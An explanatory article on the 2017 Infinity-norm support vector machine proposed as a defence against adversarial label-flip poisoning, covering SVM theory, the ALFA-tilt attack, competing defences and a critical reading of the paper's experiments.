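# Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination: the 2017 proposal of Ambra Demontis and colleagues

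## How do false labels mislead a support vector machine?

The Infinity-norm support vector machine is a two-class classifier designed to stay accurate when someone has deliberately falsified some of its training labels. It penalises the largest coefficient given to any training sample, so that no sample counts for much more than the others. Ambra Demontis, Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera, Giorgio Giacinto and Fabio Roli of the University of Cagliari proposed it in *Infinity-norm Support Vector Machines against Adversarial Label Contamination*, in the CEUR-WS proceedings of the First Italian Conference on Cybersecurity (ITASEC17), held in Venice in January 2017.

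The work belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of learning systems that somebody is trying to fool. An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model, such as a malware file, so that the model misclassifies it. A poisoning attack corrupts the model's training data. A label flip is a simple kind of poisoning in which the attacker changes a training sample's label to the opposite class and leaves its features unchanged.

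### How the classifier learns

A support vector machine (SVM) learns from examples that people have already sorted. Demontis (2018), in the doctoral thesis *Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, explains the idea with many screws and hammers, each plotted by its length and width. The task is to find a line between the two groups. Length and width are the features, and the label y is −1 for a screw and +1 for a hammer. In malware detection, −1 stands for a legitimate file and +1 for a malicious one. A linear classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each feature and b is a constant, and the sign of f(x) gives the class.

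Many lines would separate the hammers from the screws. The SVM looks for one with a wide margin, meaning a broad strip on either side that is as free of samples as possible. A hammer slightly smaller than any in the training set then still lands on the correct side. Training minimises this objective:

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The first term is the regulariser. The margin is 2/‖w‖ wide, so small feature weights mean a wide margin. The second term adds up the hinge loss, which depends on the product y f(x), a value that is positive when a sample lies on its own side of the boundary. The loss is 0 when the product is 1 or more, 0.6 when it is 0.4, and 3 when the sample is on the wrong side at −2. The factor C sets the weight of the total loss relative to the width of the margin, so a low C means strong regularisation.

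The same classifier has a second form, built from training samples instead of features:

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b, with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C

Here k is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two samples are. The coefficient αᵢ determines how much training sample i contributes to the decision. If the kernel is a plain inner product, the formula reduces to the linear classifier. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is 1 for two identical samples and falls towards 0 as they move apart, which allows a curved decision boundary.

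The hinge loss usually makes most of the α values zero. A sample beyond the margin has no loss, even if the boundary moves slightly, so it does not affect the boundary's final position and its coefficient is 0. A sample inside the margin or on the wrong side has a loss that grows at a constant rate, and its coefficient is the upper limit C. Only samples exactly on the edge of the margin can have coefficients between 0 and C. The decision function depends only on the samples with non-zero coefficients, which are called support vectors.

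If an attacker flips the label of a sample deep inside its own class, where y g(x) was 2 and the coefficient was 0, the product becomes −2 and the loss becomes 3. Unless the boundary moves far enough to fit the sample, its coefficient jumps to C, the highest value allowed, and it pulls the boundary in the wrong direction. Demontis and colleagues see this sparsity as a security risk because, when few samples have nonzero coefficients, a handful of mislabeled samples can make up a large share of them. C limits the influence of any one sample, but a high C still allows a large influence.

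### How an attacker gets at the labels

Training data often include labels from many people. Server-side spam filters let users correct the label on an incoming message, and the provider may retrain the filter on those corrections. An attacker can open an account and mislabel mail on purpose. PDFRate, an online tool for detecting malware in PDF files, also accepts feedback from its users. Labelling by experts is expensive, so some organisations pay workers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk to do it, and some services pay such workers to carry out malicious tasks. Researchers who build detectors for paid malicious campaigns take training data from these services' websites. The services' administrators can contaminate those data before the researchers collect them, as Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) point out in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, first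 published in *Neurocomputing* in 2015.

Most of these are ways an attacker could tamper with labels, not recorded incidents, and they give an attacker less freedom than the experiments assume. Somebody with a spam account controls only the labels on mail sent to that account, whereas the attacker in the experiments can flip any label in the training set, up to a fixed number, with each flip counting equally toward the limit. Xiao and colleagues list this equal weighting among the limitations of their work.

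The 2017 paper also assumes the attacker has perfect knowledge, including the exact coefficients of the SVM. A more realistic attacker would have to collect similar data, train a substitute classifier and use it to plan the label flips. Demontis and colleagues defend this assumption because it lets them estimate the greatest damage a system could suffer, and they add that a defender should not count on secrecy.

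### Random flips and chosen flips

The simplest attack flips a randomly chosen fraction of the labels and requires no knowledge of the classifier. Its false labels tend to offset one another, because some pull the boundary one way and some the other. A skilled attacker would want the set of flips that most reduces accuracy on clean data. Finding that set is NP-hard, so an exact search is practical only for small problems. With 200 samples and 20 flips, there are more than 10²⁷ possible sets, and testing each one requires training a new SVM.

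ALFA-tilt (from "adversarial label-flip attack") uses the angle between the boundaries learned from clean and falsified data as a simpler substitute for the test error. An earlier version appeared in Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011). If samples are spread evenly across the feature space, a larger angle means that more of them fall on the wrong side of the boundary. Real data are rarely spread so evenly, so the angle only approximates the error.

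The attack begins with an SVM trained on the clean labels and favours flips among samples that this SVM classifies confidently. As in the example above, those are the samples that go from no influence to a great deal. It then draws a random boundary and gives preference to positive samples on one side of it and negative samples on the other. After the flips, the false labels in both classes agree with one and the same wrong boundary, so their pulls add up. The attacker retrains the SVM, measures how far the boundary has turned, repeats the procedure with fresh random boundaries and keeps the set of flips that turned it most. (The formula in Xiao and colleagues as printed maximises the cosine of the angle, which would favour a boundary that does not move at all. The surrounding text makes it plain that they want the largest angle.)

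In their experiments, the damage depended greatly on which labels were flipped. On five public datasets, with 20% of the training labels flipped, ALFA-tilt and three other carefully planned attacks raised the test error to close to 50%, about what random guessing would give. With random flips, the error barely reached 30%. Flipping the labels of the samples farthest from the boundary worked rather well against linear SVMs but poorly against SVMs with an RBF kernel.

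Another of the planned attacks was usually the most damaging. It builds up groups of label flips that do more harm together, but it takes much more computing time. In one test on synthetic data, Xiao and colleagues trained an SVM with an RBF kernel on 200 samples from two classes that a parabola separates perfectly. Flipping 20 labels, or 10%, raised the error on 800 test samples from 2.5% to 21.75%.

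That result also counts against earlier work in robust statistics, which recommended bounded kernels such as the RBF kernel because they limit the effect of a training sample with extreme feature values. An attacker who flips labels does not change the feature values, so the bound does not help, and flipped labels may even distort a curved boundary more easily than a straight one.

### Two earlier ways to spread the coefficients

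If false labels mislead an SVM because its decision depends on only a few samples, one remedy is to make it depend on more of them. Biggio and colleagues did this in 2011 with the label-noise robust SVM, or LN-robust SVM, which makes a small change to the kernel matrix, the table of similarities Kᵢⱼ between every pair of training samples.

They assume that each label has flipped independently with the same probability µ. An SVM in its second form finds the coefficients by minimising

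½ Σᵢⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ Kᵢⱼ − Σᵢ αᵢ

within the limits on α and with equal totals for the two classes. A flip multiplies a label by −1, so under the assumption each label carries a random sign with an average of 1 − 2µ. For two different samples the signs are independent, and the product yᵢyⱼ shrinks on average by the factor (1 − 2µ)², which equals 1 − S with S = 4µ(1 − µ). For a sample paired with itself the two signs are the same and cancel. The expected matrix therefore keeps its diagonal, while every other entry is multiplied by 1 − S. At µ = 0.1, for instance, S is 0.36 and the off-diagonal entries fall to 64% of their old size.

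To see why this evens out the coefficients, put the new matrix into the objective:

½(1 − S) Σᵢⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ Kᵢⱼ + ½ S Σᵢ Kᵢᵢ αᵢ² − Σᵢ αᵢ

The middle term is new, and it penalizes the square of each coefficient. Two coefficients of 1 have squares that add up to 2, whereas a 2 and a 0 give 4, so sharing the same total evenly gives a smaller penalty. The first term, through which samples make one another redundant, weakens at the same time. In the extreme case of µ = 0.5, S is 1 and the samples no longer interact in the objective. With an RBF kernel and classes of equal size, all the coefficients are then equal.

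The 2017 paper gives S = µ(1 − µ), without the factor of 4. This looks like a mistake, since µ(1 − µ) can never exceed 0.25 and the paper also uses S = 0.5. With the factor included, S = 0.5 corresponds to a flip probability of about 15%.

The correction adds little computation because the rest of the training is unchanged. It should make the most difference at high C, since at low C many coefficients already equal the same upper limit and there is less to even out. The method also depends on a reliable estimate of the share of flipped labels, as Demontis and colleagues note. Cross-validation, which trains on one part of the data and scores on the rest, is a doubtful way to choose µ because the part used for scoring is contaminated too. A good score may only mean that the classifier has learned the false labels, so a defender needs some other estimate of how many labels are wrong.

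The method also assumes that labels flip independently and with equal probability. This describes careless labelling, but ALFA-tilt coordinates its flips. Any protection the method gives against such an attack comes from the more even coefficients, not from an accurate model of the attacker. The method was presented as a heuristic, and Demontis and colleagues, including Biggio, gave this as a reason to look for one with a firmer theoretical basis.

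The least-squares SVM (LS-SVM) spreads the coefficients by changing the loss, although its inventors' aim was to replace the SVM's quadratic optimisation problem with a set of linear equations. It penalises the square of each sample's error, eᵢ = 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ). The hinge loss ignores a sample once it is past the margin, but the squared loss penalises any distance from the target, even when the sample is too far on the correct side. Suykens, Lukas and Vandewalle, in *Sparse Least Squares Support Vector Machine Classifiers* (2000), show that each coefficient is proportional to that sample's error. It is zero only if the sample hits the target exactly, so nearly every sample contributes. They regarded this as a drawback and proposed pruning the smallest coefficients, but it is what makes the LS-SVM attractive as a defence against label flips.

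Coefficients can all be non-zero and still be uneven. In a standard SVM, a flipped sample's coefficient cannot exceed C. In an LS-SVM, it grows with the sample's error and has no fixed ceiling, so a false label far on the wrong side can still strongly affect the classifier. Suykens, De Brabanter and colleagues (2002) warn in *Weighted least squares support vector machines* that a squared error without regularisation may be less robust to outliers. In their tests, which fitted curves to noisy data rather than classifying samples, the ordinary LS-SVM held up quite well against three strong outliers, and a second round of training that gave large errors less weight improved it further. This suggests that much of an LS-SVM's robustness comes from regularisation. The squared loss makes every sample contribute to the decision, but only strong regularisation keeps the largest coefficients down,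 and it does so indirectly, whereas the 2017 proposal penalises the largest coefficient itself.

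## How does an infinity-norm penalty limit the influence of one feature or sample?

The penalty on the largest coefficient comes from work on evasion attacks. In a linear classifier with four features and b = 0, the weights (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both give the input (1, 1, 1, 1) a score of 4. An attacker who sets the first feature to zero lowers the score to 0 with the first set of weights, but only to 3 with the second. If the features are words in a spam email, the attacker has to delete one word to bring the score to zero with the first set and four words with the second.

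The infinity norm of a vector, written ‖w‖∞, is the largest absolute value among its entries, here 4 and 1. The ℓ1 norm, ‖w‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values. Demontis uses both to limit what an attacker can achieve by changing x into x′:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖w‖∞ · ‖x − x′‖₁

An attacker reaches this limit by putting the whole change into the feature with the largest weight. An ℓ1 limit does not strictly restrict the number of altered features, since it also allows many tiny changes. But if every feature lies between 0 and 1, altering k of them produces an ℓ1 change of at most k, and the attacker does the most damage by concentrating the change in a few features. Attacks under an ℓ1 limit are therefore called sparse attacks.

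Evenly spread weights help more against some kinds of change than others. The table gives the largest change in score that an attacker can cause with a change of size 1, for three ways of measuring size.

| Measure of the change | Weights (4, 0, 0, 0) | Weights (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes (ℓ1) | 4 | 1 |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | 4 | 2 |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | 4 | 4 |

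Each row is a norm of w, the dual of the norm that measures the change. The dual norm ‖w‖* is the maximum of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The infinity norm and the ℓ1 norm are each other's duals, and the ℓ2 norm is its own. Spreading the weights protects well against someone who rewrites a few features, but not against someone who shifts every feature by the same small amount.

### Regularisation as protection against altered data

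A theorem turns this observation about a trained classifier into a rule for training one. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, suppose that somebody shifts each training sample xᵢ by a vector uᵢ, within a total budget of Σ‖uᵢ‖* ≤ c. They look for the classifier with the lowest hinge loss under the worst possible shifts:

min over w, b of max over u₁, …, uₙ of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − uᵢ) + b))

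They prove that this is equivalent to an ordinary regularised problem with no attacker in it:

min over w, b of c‖w‖ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

By the definition of the dual norm, one unit of the attacker's budget can lower a sample's score by at most ‖w‖, and the hinge loss never rises faster than the score falls. A total budget of c can therefore add at most c‖w‖ to the loss, however the attacker divides it among samples. The attacker reaches this limit by using the whole budget on one sample that already has a positive loss. For example, suppose a sample has y f(x) = 0.4, and so a loss of 0.6, and the attacker has an ℓ1 budget of 0.5. The loss rises to 1.1 with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and to 2.6 with weights (4, 0, 0, 0).

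The theorem requires training samples that no linear boundary can separate, so at least one sample is always on the wrong side, where the attacker's whole budget adds to the loss. If all the samples lay well beyond the margin, the attacker would use some of the budget just to move one of them back to the margin, and c‖w‖ would overstate the damage.

Choosing a regulariser therefore amounts to making an assumption about the disturbance. A disturbance bounded in ℓ2 norm leads to the ℓ2 penalty of the ordinary SVM, up to a change in C, and one bounded in ℓ1 norm leads to the infinity-norm penalty. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) applied this to evasion attacks and recommended the infinity norm against sparse ones. It also noted that strong infinity-norm regularisation tends to make all the weights equal in absolute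 value.

The same levelling appears in signal processing. *Democratic Representations* (2014) studies the vector with the smallest infinity norm that reproduces a given signal to within a fixed error. Most entries of this vector have the same low maximum magnitude. The penalty depends only on the largest entry, so once one entry has reached a given size, the others can grow to that size without increasing the penalty.

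### From features to samples

The Infinity-norm SVM applies this penalty to training samples. For any input x, Demontis and colleagues take its kernel values with all n training samples, k(x, x₁), …, k(x, xₙ), and treat these n numbers as its features. A linear classifier on such features has one weight for each training sample:

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

Training minimises

‖α‖∞ + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ))

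Demontis's thesis calls this the Dual Infinity-norm SVM, which distinguishes it from the version that penalises feature weights.

The objective looks awkward because both the largest absolute value and the hinge loss have corners. Two kinds of extra variable remove them. Let t be a common bound on every coefficient, and let ξᵢ be the loss of sample i. The problem becomes:

minimise t + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to −t ≤ αᵢ ≤ t, yᵢ g(xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0, for every i

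Since t appears in the objective, training lowers it until it equals the largest |αᵢ|. The problem is linear in α, b, t and ξ, so standard linear programming solvers can handle it. The ordinary SVM requires a quadratic programme, and Demontis and colleagues list simpler training as an advantage of their proposal. However, because the coefficients are similar in size, few are zero, so the classifier has to compare each new input with nearly all the training samples, rather than only with the support vectors as an ordinary SVM does.

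In the ordinary SVM, C is a fixed cap on each coefficient, and a coefficient can reach it regardless of the others' values. In the Infinity-norm SVM, training sets the cap t, and C only sets how heavily errors are penalized relative to t. C still limits the coefficients indirectly. Setting every αᵢ to 0 and b to the label of the larger class gives an objective of 2C for each sample in the smaller class, so the trained t cannot exceed 2C times the number of samples in that class. A low C therefore keeps all the coefficients small.

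The Infinity-norm SVM also lets each coefficient take either sign. In the ordinary SVM, sample i enters the decision function as αᵢyᵢ with αᵢ ≥ 0, so a sample labelled negative can only lower the scores of similar inputs. The Infinity-norm SVM has no yᵢ in its decision function. The label affects the training loss but doesn't fix the coefficient's sign, so a sample with a false label can support its true class.

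An ordinary SVM needs a positive semi-definite kernel, meaning one that behaves like an inner product, because otherwise its quadratic objective may not be convex. The linear programme uses kernel values only as coefficients in linear constraints, so, as Demontis and colleagues point out, the method also works with indefinite kernels, which do not meet this condition.

Mangasarian had already described a more general form of this classifier in *Data Mining via Support Vector Machines*. His generalised SVM minimises the training errors plus any convex function of the sample coefficients, typically a norm, and accepts any kernel, even a discontinuous one. The problem becomes a linear programme with norms such as ℓ1 and ℓ∞, whose unit balls have flat faces. The Infinity-norm SVM is the case where the convex function is the infinity norm. Demontis and colleagues added the use of this norm as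 a defence against false labels. Mangasarian's purpose was close to the opposite, since he wanted to suppress the coefficients so that there were as few support vectors as possible.

### An example with ten samples

A made-up dataset, small enough to solve by hand, shows how a false label affects the two classifiers. Five samples form a positive group and five form a negative group. The kernel is 1 for two samples in the same group and 0 for two in different groups, and C = 1. An attacker relabels one of the positive samples as negative.

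All five samples in the positive group have the same kernel values, so any classifier of this kind gives them the same score. Raising that score from −1 to +1 lowers the loss of each of the four correctly labelled samples by 2 and raises the loss of the relabelled one by 2, so the total loss falls by 6. The Infinity-norm SVM can score the groups at +1 and −1 with the smallest penalty by giving every sample a coefficient of magnitude 0.2, which adds only 0.2 to the objective.

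| | Infinity-norm SVM | Ordinary SVM (αᵢyᵢ) |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled positive | +0.2 | −1 |
| Other four positives | +0.2 each | +2 in total |
| Five negatives | −0.2 each | −1 in total |
| b | 0 | 0 |
| Score of the positive group | +1 | +1 |
| Score of the negative group | −1 | −1 |

The relabelled sample has the highest coefficient the ordinary SVM allows, and it works against its own group. The other four positives need coefficients totalling +2 to outweigh it. The Infinity-norm SVM gives the same sample +0.2, as it would have with the true label. Still, each sample gets the same score from both classifiers, and both get the two groups right, so more even coefficients do not guarantee better predictions.

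Relabelling three of the five positives makes both classifiers fail on the positive group, whatever the value of C. Most labels in that group are now negative, and its samples are identical under the kernel, so nothing in the data indicates the true class.

A very low C causes failure much sooner. With one false label, separating the groups reduces the total loss by 6, which lowers the objective by 6C, but the coefficients add 0.2 to it. Below C = 1/30, the increase exceeds the reduction, so the Infinity-norm SVM sets every αᵢ to 0 and b to −1 and classifies every sample as negative. With clean labels, this happens only below C = 1/50, so for C between 1/50 and 1/30, a single flip makes a previously perfect classifier label everything negative. A second flip raises the threshold to 1/10. The ordinary SVM has the same weakness, and with one false label it misclassifies the positive group below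 C = 1/6. The thresholds of the two classifiers are not comparable, however, because C weighs the errors against different penalties.

### Does the theorem cover false labels?

Demontis and colleagues present the infinity norm as a better-founded defence than the heuristic LN-robust SVM. They start from the theorem of Xu and colleagues, in which an ℓ1 budget leads to an infinity-norm regulariser. They then argue that an attacker who can change only a few labels adds something like sparse ℓ1 noise to the labels, so the optimal countermeasure is an infinity-norm penalty that gives all training samples the same importance.

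Suppose each label multiplies a fixed coefficient, as in Σᵢ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b, and the kernel values lie between 0 and 1, as they do with the RBF kernel. Flipping m labels then changes any score by at most 2m times the largest αᵢ, so the infinity norm of the coefficients is the right one to keep small. This bound has the same form as the one for features, with labels in place of features and sample coefficients in place of weights.

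The theorem does not establish that the penalty is optimal against label flips. The following objections are an analysis of the mathematics, not published findings about the Infinity-norm SVM. The theorem covers altered features, not altered labels. When the features are kernel values, it protects against changes in the measured similarity between samples, which a label flip does not alter. The theorem also requires that the samples not be separable. With an RBF kernel and no duplicate samples, they always are, because some choice of coefficients fits any labelling of the training set. Xu and colleagues note, for their own kernel version of the theorem, that the penalty is then only an upper limit on the damage.

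In *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017) protect the classifier against every data distribution within a certain distance of the training data, allowing labels to change as well as features. Moving a sample's features adds the length of the move to the distance, and switching its label adds a fixed amount κ. Ordinary norm regularisation is the special case in which κ is infinite, which rules out label changes. They write that such methods "implicitly assume that output measurements are exact", which is true whichever norm the regulariser uses. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Multiclass Support Vector Machine* (2024) has the same result for more than two classes.

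When κ is finite, the training problem changes in a different way from a change of norm. With the hinge loss, each sample contributes the larger of two amounts:

max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)) and max(0, 1 + yᵢ f(xᵢ)) − κλ

The first is the loss with the given label. The second is the loss with the opposite label, minus a penalty κλ for switching it, where λ is at least ‖w‖ and converts the attacker's budget into units of loss. Suppose κλ = 2 and a sample has y f(x) = 2. Its loss is 0 with the given label and 3 with the opposite label, so the sample contributes 3 − 2 = 1. This defence discourages very confident scores on the training samples, and ALFA-tilt tends to flip confidently classified samples. The defence does not require equal sample coefficients.

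Treating label flips as changes in features does not rescue the original argument, because the norm cancels out of the penalty. For a given linear classifier, flipping the label of xᵢ has the same effect on the loss as keeping the label and moving the sample until its score is negated. This changes the score by 2|f(xᵢ)|, so the shortest such move has length 2|f(xᵢ)|/‖w‖ in the dual norm. The theorem covers these moves, but to cover a set of flips, the budget c has to equal the sum of their lengths. The penalty c‖w‖ is then 2Σ|f(xᵢ)| over the flipped samples, whichever norm is used. For example, for a sample with a score of 2 and weights (1, 1, 1, 1), the move has length 4 in the ℓ1 norm and 2 in the ℓ2 norm, while ‖w‖∞ is 1 and ‖w‖₂ is 2, so the penalty is 4 in both cases.

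The number of samples the attacker alters does not determine the norm either. The norm describes how a change spreads over the features of a sample. The theorem adds up the budget over all the samples, whichever norm measures the individual shifts. Xu and colleagues also get the same regulariser when the attacker may move only one sample, because the worst attack concentrates on one sample anyway.

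More practically, the bound of 2m times the largest coefficient holds only if the coefficients stay fixed. They stay fixed in evasion, because the attacker alters an input after training. In poisoning, the attack comes before training, so false labels can change every coefficient as well as b. A cap on αᵢ limits sample i's direct contribution to the final score, but not its label's effect on the rest of the classifier.

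In an ordinary SVM, αᵢ is both the sample's coefficient in the decision function and a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how strongly the requirement yᵢ g(xᵢ) ≥ 1 affects the training objective. As Mangasarian explains, the two coincide only in special cases such as the standard SVM. In the Infinity-norm SVM, they are different quantities. The penalty limits the coefficients, but the multipliers can still go up to C, and every sample with a positive loss has a multiplier of exactly C. In the ten-sample example with one flip, the relabelled sample has a coefficient of only 0.2, but its multiplier is 1, as in the ordinary SVM. The multipliers of the other four positives add up to 1.1. With three flips, all the coefficients in the Infinity-norm SVM are 0, which is as small and even as they can be, but the classifier still gets the whole positive group wrong.

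## What did the 2017 experiments show?

Demontis and colleagues compared the Infinity-norm SVM with the ordinary SVM, the LN-robust SVM and the LS-SVM, first on artificial points in a plane, then on six public datasets and a large collection of PDF files. They report that the Infinity-norm SVM withstood the ALFA-tilt attack best in every test. It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from the infinity norm.

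### A test in two dimensions

The artificial points form two round clouds, centred at (−1, 0) for the negative class and (1, 0) for the positive class, with a variance of 0.5 in each direction. Demontis and colleagues drew 60 points for training and 40 for testing, then used ALFA-tilt to flip 18 of the training labels, or 30%. They give the errors as percentages, and the counts in brackets are the whole numbers of points that match those percentages.

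| Classifier | C | Test error, clean labels | Test error, 18 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 1 | 3% (1 of 40) | 60% (24 of 40) |
| LN-robust SVM, S = 0.1 | 1 | 5% (2 of 40) | 48% (19 of 40) |
| LS-SVM | 0.01 | 3% (1 of 40) | 38% (15 of 40) |
| Infinity-norm SVM | 0.01 | 3% (1 of 40) | 15% (6 of 40) |

An error of 60% is worse than random guessing. A straight boundary through the midpoint between the two clouds of points must rotate by about 100 degrees to produce an error that high. A rotation of about 43 degrees produces an error of 15%.

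With only 40 test points, a measured error of 15% is compatible with a true error between about 7% and 29%, and a measured error of 38% with a true error between about 24% and 53%. The infinity-norm SVM's lead over the ordinary SVM is too large to be explained by the choice of test points, but its lead over the LS-SVM is less certain. All the figures come from a single training set. Even the results with clean labels look slightly lucky, because the clouds of points overlap and the best possible boundary would misclassify about 8% of new points, or three in 40.

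Using the same value of C for all four classifiers would not have made the comparison fair, because their penalties differ. Two ran at 1 and the other two at 0.01. If the kernel was linear, the length of the weight vector w is about 1.8 for the ordinary SVM, 1.9 for the Infinity-norm SVM and 0.3 for the LS-SVM, by a rough calculation from the stated clouds with clean labels. By this estimate, the first two were regularised about equally. The LS-SVM was regularised much more strongly and still made more errors under attack, so strong regularisation alone would not explain the result. Another kernel could give different lengths, and neither the paper nor Demontis's thesis, which repeats this test, names the kernel.

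Demontis and colleagues attribute the low error to the more uniform sample coefficients. They could have checked this by also running the ordinary SVM at C = 0.01. With a linear kernel and clean labels, about nine in ten of its training samples would then have had the same maximum coefficient. If uniform coefficients protect a classifier, that SVM should also have had a low error.

If the kernel is linear, the shape of the data could also explain the result. In that case w = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ, so if no coefficient can exceed t, the largest possible weight on a feature is t times the sum of that feature's absolute values over the training set. In these clouds the average absolute value is about 1.05 for the first feature and 0.56 for the second. A given weight on the second feature therefore requires nearly twice the t, and incurs nearly twice the penalty, that the same weight on the first would, whatever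 the labels are. Only the first feature separates the classes, so the penalty favours the correct boundary even when many labels are false. The ordinary SVM penalises both weights equally. If the classes had differed along a direction in which the samples vary little, the infinity-norm penalty would have favoured the wrong boundary.

The experiments ran the LN-robust SVM with S = 0.1, which was far too low for the attack. Under the 2011 definition, S = 4µ(1 − µ), where µ is the flip probability, this value fits a µ of about 2.6%. For 30% flips S should be 0.84, which would have cut the off-diagonal kernel entries to 16% of their size instead of 90%. The formula printed in the 2017 paper omits the factor of 4 and gives 0.21 for 30% flips, still twice the value used. The 48% error therefore reflects a bad underestimate of the number of false labels, and is weak evidence of how the method performs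 with a good estimate.

### Six public datasets

Because the harm from label flips depends strongly on the data, Demontis and colleagues repeated the comparison on six standard datasets: ionosphere, breast-cancer, heart, diabetes, liver-disorders and sonar. They scaled every feature to lie between −1 and 1, split each dataset at random into 60% for training and 40% for testing, and averaged the accuracy over five such splits. The attacker flipped between 0 and 50% of the training labels, either at random or with ALFA-tilt. They ran every classifier with C set to 0.001, 0.01, 1 and 100, and the LN-robust SVM with S set to 0.05 and 0.5.

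Demontis and colleagues present the results in 48 small charts, with no table of values. They judge that the LS-SVM and the Infinity-norm SVM did best at low C, where regularisation is stronger, and were the most secure classifiers under both attacks. The best value of C varied between datasets, but they conclude that the Infinity-norm SVM reached a higher level of security on all six. They report no statistical test and do not state in the text how much the results varied across the five splits.

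These tests are fairer than the two-dimensional test because every classifier ran at every value of C. But the values are 10 or 100 times apart, so a classifier's best setting may lie between them. A defender also has to choose C without a clean test set, and the paper gives no procedure for this. Xiao and colleagues used cross-validation to tune ordinary SVMs with an RBF kernel, and got values of C between 1 and 64 on their five datasets. The scales are not directly comparable, but a defender who tunes the Infinity-norm SVM in the same way could choose a C well above the low values at which it resisted attacks best.

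The LS-SVM's good results suggest that this kind of protection does not require an infinity norm. The Infinity-norm SVM differs from the ordinary SVM both in its norm and in letting each coefficient take either sign. A cleaner test, which the paper does not include, would keep the Infinity-norm SVM's decision function and hinge loss but replace ‖α‖∞ with the ℓ2 norm of the same coefficients. If accuracy under attack then fell, the protection could be attributed to the infinity norm.

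The right-hand ends of the curves in the charts are of little use for ranking the methods, because at 50% random flips the labels carry no information about the true classes and no classifier can learn from them. The datasets are also small. The collection at National Taiwan University, one of the paper's sources, lists 208 samples for sonar, which leaves about 83 for testing in each split, so one misclassified sample changes the accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

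According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, researchers have widely mistaken the last field in the liver-disorders data for a diagnosis. The dataset's creators added it only to divide the records into training and test sets, and no field shows whether a person has a liver disorder. McDermott and Forsyth (2016), in *Diagnosing a disorder in a classification benchmark*, found that most of the hundreds of papers using this benchmark had misunderstood it. Demontis and colleagues do not say which field they used as the label. If they used the last one, their classifiers were learning to predict how the creators had divided the records, and the results on this dataset have no bearing on medical classification.

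### Malicious PDF files

The PDF test is the closest to a real security task. A PDF file can contain JavaScript, which attackers use to exploit flaws in the program that opens it. The data come from work on Lux0R (Corona, Maiorca and colleagues, 2014), a malware detector that looks at which built-in JavaScript functions and objects a script refers to. The 2017 test represented each file as 736 counts, one for how often each JavaScript function occurred. Some of these functions look harmless, but one that prints the date, for instance, can also help malware fill up the computer's memory.

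Demontis and colleagues describe the collection as around 12,000 malicious files and about 5,000 benign ones. *Detection of Malicious Scripting Code through Discriminant and Adversary-Aware API Analysis*, by Maiorca, Russu and colleagues in the same proceedings, reports 12,592 malicious and 5,234 benign files in what appears to be the same collection. That collection has fewer benign files because every file in it contains JavaScript, which benign PDFs seldom contain.

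Demontis and colleagues used the same scaling and splits as before. They report that the Infinity-norm SVM always performed well and had the highest accuracy under ALFA-tilt. They again present these results only as curves.

A classifier that labelled every PDF malicious would be right about 71% of the time. One that ignored the features and always predicted the more common training label would also look robust. Its accuracy would stay at 71% almost to the end of the chart, because "malicious" remains the more common label as long as fewer than half the labels are randomly flipped. A low enough C produces this behaviour, as in the ten-sample example. There is no evidence that this happened here, but an accuracy near 71% would not indicate successful learning.

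Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed malware from false alarms. Maiorca and colleagues measured the share of malware that their own PDF detector caught while wrongly flagging no more than 0.1% of benign files. Without such a limit, a program could catch all malware by calling every file malicious. Detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate would have made it easier to judge whether the Infinity-norm SVM remained usable under attack.

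The two attacks are also hard to compare at low C, because the lowest value of C in the charts is 0.00001 for random flips but 0.0001 for ALFA-tilt. Nothing in the text explains the difference, and it may be a misprint.

The PDF data would also have been a good test of the claim that the new method makes training simpler. Sixty per cent of the collection is about 10,700 files, so the linear programme contains about 114 million kernel values. At this size, training with a linear programme may be no faster than with a quadratic one, and Demontis and colleagues give no training times.

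### How strong was the attack?

To estimate the worst case, Demontis and colleagues gave the attacker perfect knowledge, but ALFA-tilt may do less damage than that. The attack tries only a limited number of random boundaries (the paper does not report how many) and chooses which labels to flip by angle rather than error. Demontis and colleagues also left out the slower and usually more damaging attack by Xiao and colleagues.

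Whether the attacker chose the flips separately for each classifier also matters, but Demontis and colleagues do not say. The published version of ALFA-tilt is designed for the ordinary SVM. It uses low values of αᵢ/C as one sign that the clean classifier gets a sample confidently right. This works in an ordinary SVM because samples beyond the margin have coefficients of 0. In the Infinity-norm SVM, most coefficients have a similar size, so they indicate little about how confidently it classifies each sample. An attacker would have to adapt the method, and the paper describes no adaptation.

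If every classifier faced the same label flips, only the ordinary SVM faced an attack designed for it, and some of the apparent robustness could come from that mismatch. In experiments with a different poisoning attack, Demontis found that training samples crafted to mislead a linear classifier did less, though still noticeable, harm to a small neural network. Label flips planned against an ordinary SVM might likewise do less harm to an Infinity-norm SVM.

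The slower attack by Xiao and colleagues could settle this. It retrains the classifier on candidate sets of label flips and counts the resulting errors. Because it does not use the coefficients, an attacker could aim it directly at the Infinity-norm SVM. This would take considerable computation, since each candidate set requires solving another linear programme, but it should be manageable on a dataset the size of sonar.

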